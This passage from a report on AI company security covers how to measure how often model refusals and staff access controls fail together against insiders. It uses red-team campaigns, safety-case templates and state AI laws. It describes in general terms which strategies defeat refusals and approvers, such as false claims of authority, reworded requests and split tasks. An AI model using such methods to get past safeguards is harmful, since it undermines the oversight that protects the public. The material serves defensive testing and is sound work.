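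Testers who repeat themselves can make the estimate too low. Suppose one kind of success appears three times only because the tester who found it kept using it. Counting those three as one discovery leaves 22 successes, six of them the only one of their kind, and raises the estimate to 27%.

The largest assumption is that the next success will come from people with similar skills and knowledge to those behind the first 24, facing the same safeguards. A real insider may know the company better, and may deliberately avoid the known kinds of trick, suspecting that the company has fixed them or started watching for them. The chance that such a person uses a new kind could be far higher than 21%. The estimate also can't show whether the missing share consists of one common trick or 20 rare ones, or how much damage they would do.

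### What a red-team rate is still good for

A red-team rate has uses other than forecasting real attacks. Even a perfect estimate for the worst strategy would not forecast them, because nobody knows how many employees will try.

One reason to test the best strategy that testers can find is to disprove a claim. Suppose the developer multiplied its safeguards' separate failure rates, 20% and 15%, and claimed that no insider would beat both more than 3% of the time. A strategy that beats both in 18 of 40 fresh campaigns refutes that claim, whether or not a real insider would think of it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticisms. The testers don't have to be typical of real insiders, and if they are less capable, the refutation is even stronger.

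Testers' success rates can also be used to compare approval processes. If the same testers beat one process twice as often as another, with the same strategies and the same time, the second is probably better against those strategies, even if neither rate predicts a real attack. Chouldechova and colleagues say that such comparisons are valid only if both rates measure the same thing and measure it accurately. They criticise a study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak and 31% for another, because the first figure was based on the best of 392 responses and the second on a single response. They also give a hypothetical example of scoring errors, in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems and a judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

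Comparisons between companies are harder to justify, since each would use its own tasks, testers and staff. GovAI recommends shared benchmarks for safeguards against biological misuse so that results are comparable across developers. But a shared benchmark could not easily cover approvers and permissions, because they differ too much between companies.

A low rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because it may only mean that the testers were poor. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on how much more often the same attackers would succeed against a weak system than against a strong one. If they beat weak systems 90% of the time and strong ones 10%, one failed attack cuts the odds that the system is weak by a factor of nine. If a second group also beats weak systems 90% of the time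 but beats strong ones 85% of the time, one failure cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5, and even five failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure by the first group.

Kaur recommends measuring how often attackers succeed against weak systems by giving them a target with a known weakness. For a joint test, the control team could plant a weakness that defeats both safeguards in one copy of the replica, without telling the free-choice testers. If the testers find it in 9 of 10 campaigns, their failure to beat the ordinary replica is evidence that its safeguards work. If they find it in only 2 of 10, that failure is weak evidence, because they usually miss a weakness that is there. Even a result of 9 in 10 applies only to weaknesses about as easy to find as the planted one.

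## Reducing the dependence and testing again

If one strategy repeatedly defeats both safeguards, a developer can strengthen either safeguard or remove whatever lets the strategy do so. Strengthening one is often easier, but it may leave the joint failure rate unchanged.

### When unlike safeguards help

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied research on separately written programs to computer security. They describe three ways to keep two defences from failing together:

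- *Separation* isolates the defences from shared causes of failure, for instance by giving them different power supplies. Independence is the most it can be expected to achieve.
- *Forced diversity* means building the defences differently, so that an influence they can't avoid sharing affects each in its own way.
- *Tailored diversity* makes each defence strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the other. In theory, both kinds of diversity can make joint failures rarer than independence predicts.

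The benefit of a second defence also depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find one another's addresses. Guessing a different password for each server takes an attacker about 13 times as much work as guessing one. A back door in software that all 13 run removes nearly all of that extra work. If corrupting one server would subvert the others, having 13 only gives the attacker more places to start.

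Refusals and access controls already work differently, so most of the remedies below separate the two further. Tailoring these remedies requires failure rates for each type of attack. Suppose the refusal fails against 30% of reworded requests and 10% of false claims of authority, while the access control fails against 2% and 24%. If the two attacks are equally common, the average failure rates are 20% and 13%, so both controls could fail together up to 13% of the time. But joint failures can't exceed 2% for reworded requests or 10% for false claims, which lowers the overall limit to 6%. If an insider always claims authority, the limit is 10%.

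### Matching the remedy to the cause

If one person can weaken both safeguards, the company should put different managers in charge of model training and permissions. Forethought would go further and have different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI does the work. It also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each model's weights in several places, so that regular checks reveal later tampering. Separating authority causes delays, since an engineer repairing a fault at night may need somebody from another team. A small company may not have enough people to do it. Colluding staff can also defeat it. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which about 10% of the crimes were conspiracies.

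If a false claim deceived both the model and an approver, permission decisions should be based on facts that the model can't supply. Software can take the requester's role and project from personnel records, and the approver can phone the named executive on a number from the company directory. This works only if AI agents can't edit those records. The software will also block honest employees whose records are out of date.

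Using helpful-only models and retraining models should both require a second person's approval. Retraining is harder to cover because technical staff fine-tune models often. If a company has 200 runs a week and each review takes 15 minutes, reviews take 50 hours a week. To save time, the company could test every model's refusals automatically after training and require a second person's approval beforehand only for the most capable models. Runs on weaker models would then get less protection.

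Two-person approval can also fail under coercion. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to open the vault together. The thieves took both managers' families hostage, according to Bunn and Sagan. Choosing the second approver at random, shortly before the decision, would make such an attack harder to plan.

An agent that inherits all of its user's access should instead get its own account, with access only to what the current task needs and no power to grant permissions. It will then stop more often to ask for files. If it stops too often, staff will start approving whatever it asks for, so the company should count these interruptions.

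Refusals should trigger alerts to a reviewer outside the requester's chain of command, since the requester's manager may be involved or have ordered the request. To catch insiders who split a task into harmless-looking parts, Forethought recommends reviewing activity over many sessions, along with information about each user's role. Both measures require someone to read colleagues' work, and both produce false alarms. If 3,000 employees each get one mistaken refusal a week, the reviewer gets 3,000 false alerts a week.

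Bunn and Sagan describe what can happen when a security system produces too many false alarms. At Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences, and nobody checked the alarms until the protesters had spent some time hammering on a building that held weapons-grade uranium. A company could limit alerts to repeated refusals, or to refusals followed by a related access request, but it would miss an insider who gives up on the model after one attempt.

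### Whether another approver helps

Adding another approver is the obvious response when approvers let false requests through, but it could reduce security. Experts made a similar proposal after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why more guards could make the sites less secure.

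An added guard may be an insider, or may bring some other weakness that defeats the whole force. Sagan compares this to adding engines to an aircraft, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. He assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too, as a fire might. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing, far higher than in reality, the chance of losing all power would be 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three.

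The second reason is that guards may relax because they expect colleagues to do the work. The third is that extra protection encourages people to take bigger risks. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Four senior managers at the company that made its booster rockets stopped supporting a delay after an official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first. Cold weather that morning made both seals fail. Managers at an AI company might similarly give more people access to a helpful-only model because two approvers now check each request.

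Experiments partly support the point about relaxing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, as radiologists do with mammograms. Some worked alone and others in pairs, one after the other. Pairs found more targets than people working alone in both experiments, but second inspectors who could see their partner's marks spent less time searching than the first inspectors. Second inspectors who couldn't see the marks showed no sign of slacking, so a second approver should decide without seeing the first approver's verdict.

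Hospitals find this hard to maintain. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), observers found that nurses double-checked between about half and nearly all of the doses that required it, depending on the setting. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. In the children's units described in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, the second signature was "performative at best". Staff lacked time, and one nurse saw no reason to recheck a dose that had been right on an earlier day. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double checks mainly in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them.

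Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had given a warning but had not shown that sites should avoid adding guards. He noted that more guards make a two-person rule possible, and that one traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five. Bunn argued that whether adding guards helps depends on how much people relax, which nobody had measured. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard would reduce the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion, such as 15% or 5%.

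The table applies these assumptions to approvers, any one of whom can block a false request.

| Approvers | Each loses 15 points per added colleague | Each loses 15% of their effectiveness | Each loses 5% of their effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second approver helps under all three assumptions, but a third may not. Bunn recommends settling such questions with performance tests designed by people independent of the guards. In a joint test, the control team could randomly assign one, two or three approvers to each request.

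The table also assumes that approvers miss false requests for unrelated reasons. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes between failures that spread from one part to another and failures with a common outside cause. An approver who relaxes because a colleague has already signed is an example of the first kind, and hiding the colleague's signature should help. Hiding it doesn't help if the same forged message fools both approvers, and in that case they need separate sources of information.

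The risk that a dishonest approver helps an insider depends on the approval rule. Suppose 1% of potential approvers are dishonest and an insider knows who they are. If any one of 20 people can approve a request, the chance that at least one will cooperate is 18%. If the insider needs two of the 20 and can choose them, the chance is 1.7%. If the company picks the two at random, the chance is about 0.01%. Requiring another signature therefore strengthens the control, but adding names to a list the requester can choose from weakens it.

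Approvers also need supervision. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's argument in *How a System Backfires* and found that security fell when a site hired guards faster than it could supervise them, because more infiltrators got in. Guards who relaxed wasted effort, but this alone did not reduce security. Expanding supervision along with the guard force prevented the decline. The simulation used assumed numbers, so it shows how hiring could backfire but not how often it does.

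### Checking that the change worked

After changing one safeguard, the company should repeat the joint test, not only the test of that safeguard. In the earlier example of 200 campaigns with 18 joint failures, the company could consider two changes to the access control. One would tighten the rules for requests that the model already refuses. The other would make approvers verify claims for themselves.

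| Campaigns out of 200 | Before | Tighter rules | Verified claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal failed | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Access control failed | 30 | 18 | 20 |
| Both failed, if independent | 6 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Both failed, observed | 18 | 18 | 6 |

Tighter rules reduced the access control's failure rate from 10% to 9% of campaigns when it was tested alone, but they prevented failures only in campaigns that the refusal would have stopped anyway. Verifying claims cut joint failures from 9% to 3% of campaigns. Among campaigns that got past the refusal, the access control's failure rate fell from 45% to 15%.

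The 95% interval for that six-point drop runs from about 1 to 11 points, and accounting for clustering by strategy would widen it. The company should run the old and new arrangements side by side in the replica, with fresh testers assigned at random. Otherwise, the drop might have occurred only because the second group of testers was weaker or because approvers remembered the first exercise.

The team should also compare results for each strategy. If joint failures from false claims fall from 12 to 1 while those from divided tasks rise from 1 to 5, an insider will switch to dividing tasks. Free-choice testers should therefore know about the change and have time to look for a way around it. Honest testers should repeat their ordinary work too, so the company can see how much longer approvals take and how many people ask for exemptions.

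The people responsible for the change should not run the retest. Bunn and Sagan report that the guard contractor at Y-12 earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in mock attacks. Its managers had told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target, and had replaced less prepared guards with better ones.

### When to test again

A joint failure rate describes one arrangement of models, people and permissions. The events below can make it out of date.

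| Event | What may have changed | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or more training of the current one | The model may refuse different requests or write more convincing lies | All strategies that use the model |
| New role structure | One person may now control both safeguards | Strategies open to the new roles |
| New agent permission or tool | An agent may now do something that used to need a person's approval | Strategies that work through agents |
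| New approval process, or many new approvers | Approvers may check different facts, or fewer | Strategies that deceive approvers |
| New helpful-only model or exemption | More people may be able to avoid refusals | Strategies that use special permissions |
| Alerts or logs moved or switched off | Insiders may get more attempts | Campaigns with repeated attempts |
| Real incident, or a leaked test report | Insiders may know a better strategy | That strategy and the previous best ones |

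The last row follows from Littlewood and Strigini's point that once a security hole becomes known, intruders may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it. The earlier mix of attacks then no longer applies.

Some changes never appear in a change log. Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute that turned off the more sensitive of its two radiation detectors every Thursday, because work in the building next door triggered it. Every employee would have known which day to choose for a theft. A company should ask staff about routine exceptions and give each estimate an expiry date, perhaps a year away, even if nothing seems to have changed.

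A small repeat test can warn of a rise in the joint failure rate between full exercises. If the rate was 3%, five or more joint failures in 40 new campaigns would be strong evidence that it had risen, since independent campaigns would produce that many less than 1% of the time at the old rate. No joint failures would be much weaker evidence that the rate had stayed low, because the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

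## Reporting the result in a safety case

The people who decide whether staff may use a new model will read the safety case, but rarely the records of 200 campaigns. If the safety case gives the two single-layer failure rates side by side, many readers will multiply them to estimate how often both layers fail. The argument itself therefore has to include the measured joint failure rate and the evidence that would overturn it.

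### Adding up safeguards tested apart

Clymer and colleagues offer a model to work from. Their imaginary developer sells access to an AI assistant that could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the assistant adds no more than an agreed amount of risk, and makes three main claims:

- The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
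- It won't do so while the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, which include correcting any dangerous weakness within a month.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

To gather evidence for the second claim, red-teamers first try to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent evading safeguards. The developer uses these curves to estimate how long the safeguards would delay a novice and how many novices would give up.

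Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. Getting all 100 past the safeguards adds 30 days. Suppose also that 40% of novices would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 50, and that those who get all the answers have a 5% chance of causing the harm. The safeguards then cut the success rate from 2% of attempts to 0.5%. To estimate the added risk, the developer multiplies the 0.5% by the expected number of attempts and the damage from each success, then subtracts the harm that novices would do without any assistant.

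The developer tests account bans separately from the other safeguards, because constant bans would interrupt the red-teamers and make their results erratic. In the main evaluation, red-teamers keep their accounts and take a time penalty for each ban. A second red team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a general reason for this approach: testing every safeguard at once is often impractical.

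The method captures some dependence, because the main evaluation counts the bans that each red-teamer would have incurred, so a jailbreak that triggers many bans takes more time than one that triggers few. But the time needed to replace an account is measured separately, with different people doing different work. Adding it to the red-teamers' time assumes that it doesn't depend on the jailbreak strategy, and that work on one obstacle doesn't help with the other. This is plausible for a novice outsider, since finding words that fool a model is little help in faking an identity. The assumption would fail if a criminal sold verified accounts bundled with a working jailbreak.

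An insider could defeat both safeguards in less time than the sum of the times needed to defeat each one separately. If beating the refusals takes six hours and obtaining a permission takes ten, the sum is 16 hours. But if the permission gives access to a helpful-only model, which isn't trained to refuse, the insider needs only ten hours.

Two other parts of the argument don't carry over to insiders. To show that the safeguards will stay in place, the developer relies on its own commitments and on a judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them, but an insider might have both. The month allowed for corrections also depends on the harm being slow. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk crosses the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, whereas an insider might copy a model's weights in an afternoon. They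 leave such fast harms to future work. A safety case about insiders can keep their structure, but it needs to replace their sum of times with a measured joint result.

### Refusals under "means", access under "opportunity"

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, published in April 2026, Oscar Delaney and colleagues set out what a developer should report about the models its own staff use. They treat dishonest insiders and misbehaving AI systems as separate threats, and sort the evidence about each under three headings. For insiders, the headings work like this:

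| Heading | Question | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Could an insider with the model's help cause the harm? | How much the model adds to what public models can do, and whether it refuses harmful requests from authorised staff |
| Motive | Does anyone want to? | Background checks, breaches of security rules, and how the company deals with worrying behaviour |
| Opportunity | Could an insider do it undetected? | Who may use which model, how many people have each kind of access, approvals, monitoring and security tests |

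Trained refusals therefore come under means, and access controls under opportunity. Delaney and colleagues want developers to argue under all three headings, so that the safety case still holds if new evidence undermines one of the arguments. Having three arguments protects the case less if a single discovery can undermine two of them.

A permission that includes a helpful-only model gives its holder a model that refuses almost nothing. Delaney and colleagues ask for the number of people with such access and put it under opportunity, but the refusal results under means don't apply to those people. A company could report that its model refuses 95% of harmful requests from staff, and several pages later that 40 people can use a helpful-only version. Both statements could be true, and a reader might never connect them.

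A joint figure connects the means and opportunity arguments by giving the access control's failure rate among campaigns that beat the refusal. In the 200-campaign example, this rate is 45%, so the opportunity argument still holds for 55% of the campaigns in which the means argument fails.

Where the threat is an AI system, Delaney and colleagues already ask developers to report tests in which a model tries to defeat the full set of controls on it. For insiders, they list tests of jailbreak resistance and attempts to break into company systems under separate headings. A joint test is the equivalent of the full-set test for human insiders, and a company could report it under "opportunity" with a cross-reference from "means".

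Their standard for safety is also relative, because a developer has to show that internal use poses no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI does. A joint test can provide part of this comparison if some testers get only a public model. If those testers complete the forbidden tasks as often as testers with the internal model, getting past the internal model's refusals gained the second group little, and most of the protection has to come from the access control.

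The guide also warns about scope, quoting Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which says the company's security standard could not then handle sophisticated insiders. Testers who play disgruntled engineers for a day provide little evidence about an employee working with a foreign intelligence service, so a safety case should not cite their results as strong evidence about that threat.

### What the law requires

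California and New York require large developers to assess risks from internal use, but neither state asks how often safeguards fail together.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law's main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, reviews its protections before extensive internal use of a model, and secures unreleased weights against both insiders and outsiders. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

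The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same duties, and summaries go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers could already register in November 2026, when the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law.

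Both states define catastrophic risk in a way that may leave out some insider misuse. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a model must have done one of three things in it: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded human control. An insider who gets a model's help with a biological weapon clearly fits this definition. An insider who personally directs a model through a cyberattack may not, because a human is overseeing it.

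In Europe, the relevant document is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Delaney and colleagues, signatories must protect against insider threats, describe their security measures and how they have used the model, and justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. Delaney and colleagues think the European rules arguably cover internal use, though less clearly than the American laws do. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the original timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Delaney and colleagues describe no duty to measure dependence, but the detailed justification would be the natural place to report a joint result.

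Illinois has gone furthest on outside checks. Its law also takes effect in January 2027, and its duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must then hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the law and the company's internal controls for compliance. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without assessing whether they were the right tests.

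A developer can make a voluntary joint test legally binding by committing in its published framework to run one every year. California and New York both require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first breach and up to $3 million for later ones.

There is a reasonable case against writing a particular statistic into law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A statute that required an odds ratio would probably become outdated. A regulator could instead ask whether the same campaigns tested both safeguards, and in how many of those campaigns both failed.

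### A sample argument

Safety cases usually break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) also includes *defeaters*, reasons why the evidence might not support the claim. Writing these down in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away bad results.

The sample below uses results from the 200-campaign example, the retest of its worst strategy, and the 200 free-choice campaigns, in which testers planned their own attacks. All intervals are at the 95% level.

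| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Refusals and access controls together stop at least 80% of one-day attempts by insiders in the tested roles who plan their own attack |
| End-to-end success rate | 24 of 200 free-choice campaigns (12%, interval 8% to 17%) |
| Single-layer failure rates | Refusal: 40 of 200 (20%, interval 15% to 26%). Access control: 30 of 200 (15%, interval 10% to 21%) |
| Joint failure rate | 18 of 200 (9%, interval 5% to 14%). Independence predicts 3% |
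| Access control after a failed refusal | Failed in 18 of 40 campaigns (45%, interval 29% to 62%) |
| Worst strategy | A false claim of authority, which beat both safeguards in 18 of 40 retests (45%, interval 29% to 62%) |
| Exception to the claim | The safeguards don't reliably stop an insider who knows the worst strategy |
| Extra protection | Until approvers verify claims for themselves, nobody in the tested roles may request access to the real weights |
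| Untested causes | Bribes, threats, colluding colleagues, orders from a determined executive, and attacks lasting longer than a day |
| Expiry date | One year after the last campaign, or sooner if a change calls for a retest |

The claim rests on the end-to-end rate. The joint failure rate is there to warn readers against multiplying the two single-layer rates.

If the ten strategies are treated as a sample from a larger set, the interval for the joint failure rate widens from 5%–14% to about 1%–27%, because one strategy produced 12 of the 18 joint failures. Anyone who reports the narrower interval in a safety case should state that it applies only to the ten strategies tested.

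The limit of 80% also leaves little room for error. The upper end of the end-to-end interval is 17% if all 200 campaigns are independent. If instead 20 testers ran ten each, and differences between testers accounted for 5% of the variation in results, the upper end would rise to about 19% and the claim would still hold. At 10% of the variation, the upper end would reach about 20%, which is at the claim's threshold.

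Stopping four out of five attempts would not be good enough for a developer's most dangerous model. The sample is limited to that claim because the evidence doesn't support a stronger one, and the extra protection covers the known gap. If the company's board had set a 5% limit on successful attacks, the same evidence would show that the company had failed to meet it.

The company would withdraw or revise the claim if any of these things happened:

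- Approvers at their normal desks accept many more false requests than approvers in the replica did.
- Free-choice testers usually miss a weakness that the control team has planted for them.
- Somebody finds a helpful-only model, or a person with control over both safeguards, that was missing from the team's list.
- At least 12 of the next 40 free-choice campaigns succeed.

The last of these would raise the upper end of the interval for all 240 campaigns above 20%. The true rate could still be below 20%, but the company bears the burden of proof, so losing the support for the claim is reason enough to stop relying on it. Delaney and colleagues recommend sending regulators an updated safety case within 14 days when new evidence invalidates the old one.

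### When some results are missing

Many companies will have tested each safeguard only separately. They can still report a range for how often both fail, from the rate if failures are independent to the rate if they overlap completely. The table shows this range for individual failure rates of 20% and 15%.

| Access control's failure rate when the refusal fails | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15% (independence) | 3% |
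| 25% | 5% |
| 45% | 9% |
| 75% (complete overlap) | 15% |

Joint failures could in theory be rarer than 3%, but a safety case should not rely on the safeguards covering each other's weaknesses until someone has shown that they do.

The most useful row in the table is the one where the decision changes. If the company can accept a joint failure rate of up to 5%, its safety case holds only if the access control stops at least 75% of the campaigns that beat the refusal. Reviewers can then debate whether 75% is believable, which is easier than debating a correlation. Until there is evidence about how many of these campaigns the access control stops, the safety case should use the 15% joint failure rate in the bottom row.

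Gaps in a joint test need the same treatment. Suppose a fault destroyed the access-control logs for 10 of the 40 campaigns that beat the refusal, and the other 30 include 14 joint failures. If the access control failed in those 10 at its overall rate of 15%, the joint failure rate is about 8%. If it failed in all 10, the rate is 12%. The company should report both figures rather than assume that those 10 campaigns resembled the rest, because whatever beat a safeguard may also have stopped the logging, as Anthropic's flag did.

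Replacing the range with one assumed correlation can mislead, because the result depends heavily on the correlation chosen. In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) proposed a layered defence for government chatbots and estimated from earlier research that a gradual attack would get past four of its layers 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% of the time. If the layers failed independently, 0.045% of attacks would beat all four. Patil also gave combined rates of 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2% for assumed correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The highest of these four combined rates is about 180 times the lowest, and nobody had observed the four layers failing together.

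The last figure is also impossible, because an attack that beats all four layers has to beat the human reviewers, and Patil assumed that only 5% of attacks would do that. The formula given for these calculations actually produces 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%. Patil acknowledges that the correlation is only an estimate and says that measuring it is essential.

A correlation measured on another system is slightly better than an unmeasured one. A company can use it to choose which rows of a table to show, as long as the safety case labels it as an assumption and also gives the results for complete overlap.

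### Whether the numbers are too precise

Goemans and colleagues would object to some of this. In their template, which concerns AI-assisted cyberattacks, they set the limit in words ("no unacceptable cyber risk") rather than as a number. They argue that tying test results to a numerical limit would suggest rigour the field doesn't yet have.

Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but still think an uncertain model generally helps more than none. They also warn that if a developer handles uncertainty in the usual way, by making every assumption cautious, its evaluations may raise false alarms and burden the company for no reason.

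The objection is much stronger against forecasts than against counts. It is a fact about the exercise that 18 of 200 campaigns beat both safeguards, even if the scorers could have disagreed about one or two of them. The precision becomes false when the company converts that count into a yearly risk. If insiders make between one attempt every ten years and two attempts every year, and 12% of attempts succeed, the company should expect a successful attack between about once every 83 years and about once every four years. Nearly all of that twentyfold range comes from a guess about how many employees will turn dishonest, and more red-teaming would not narrow it.

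Verbal descriptions can also mislead. "Two strong and independent layers of protection" means that the layers fail independently, which the example's results contradict, even though the phrase sounds more modest than a percentage. If the report instead gives "9%, where independence predicts 3%", a reader can check the figures and find any error.

A sensible compromise is to report the counts and intervals from the exercise as numbers, and to state in words whether the overall risk is acceptable, naming the person who made that judgement. The percentages should be rounded, since writing 9% as 9.0% adds nothing when the interval runs from 5% to 14%.

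### Who should see what

A joint test's findings could help the insiders it is meant to stop. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that developers put their reporting on insiders in a separate, confidential annex for regulators. They note that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of break-in tests. But if everything is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company tested carefully or never ran the test.

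| Item | Public | Regulator, in confidence | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, number of campaigns, reviewer's name and expiry date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single-layer, joint and end-to-end rates, with intervals | Yes, after urgent repairs | Yes | Yes |
| Results for each class of strategy | Only once repaired | Yes | Yes |
| Untested causes | In broad terms | Yes | Yes |
| Testers' exact steps | No | For inspection at the company | Yes |
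| Records of every campaign | No | For inspection at the company | Yes |

Publishing the overall rates gives away little. An employee who reads that 12% of attacks succeeded learns that most attempts fail, which may deter an opportunist. But if the company published that false claims of authority work 45% of the time, the same employee would learn what to try. The company should set a deadline for repairs, perhaps 90 days, so that it can't use an unfinished repair as a permanent excuse for withholding such details.

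California and New York let developers redact the documents they publish, for reasons that include protecting security and trade secrets. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. Both states also forbid materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer might struggle to rely on that exception if it publishes two low failure rates while knowing that both safeguards fail together three times as often as a reader would expect from those rates.

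The confidential summaries that regulators receive have some protection. In California, reports on internal use are exempt from public records requests, and only officials with a specific need may read them. New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange such reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing would help small states with few experts, but every additional reader makes a leak more likely. The exact steps should therefore stay at the company, where officials can inspect them in the testers' restricted report.

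An outside reviewer needs more information than the regulator does, because the reviewer has to check the figures that everyone else relies on. The reviewer should get the plan and scoring rules as they stood before the first campaign, the list of common causes with the permission records that support it, and the logs of every campaign, including any the company abandoned.

A reviewer can check the scoring without rereading every campaign. Suppose the company's scorers missed five joint failures among the 182 campaigns they scored as something else. A reviewer who reread a random 40 of those campaigns would have about a 72% chance of finding at least one. It would be better to reread all 34 campaigns in which exactly one safeguard failed, since changing a single verdict would turn any of them into a joint failure, and then reread a random sample of the 148 in which both safeguards held.

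The reviewer should also write a short public statement, which the company may edit only for security reasons. It should state whether the records support the published rates, which records the company withheld, and whether the reviewer would have made the same claim.
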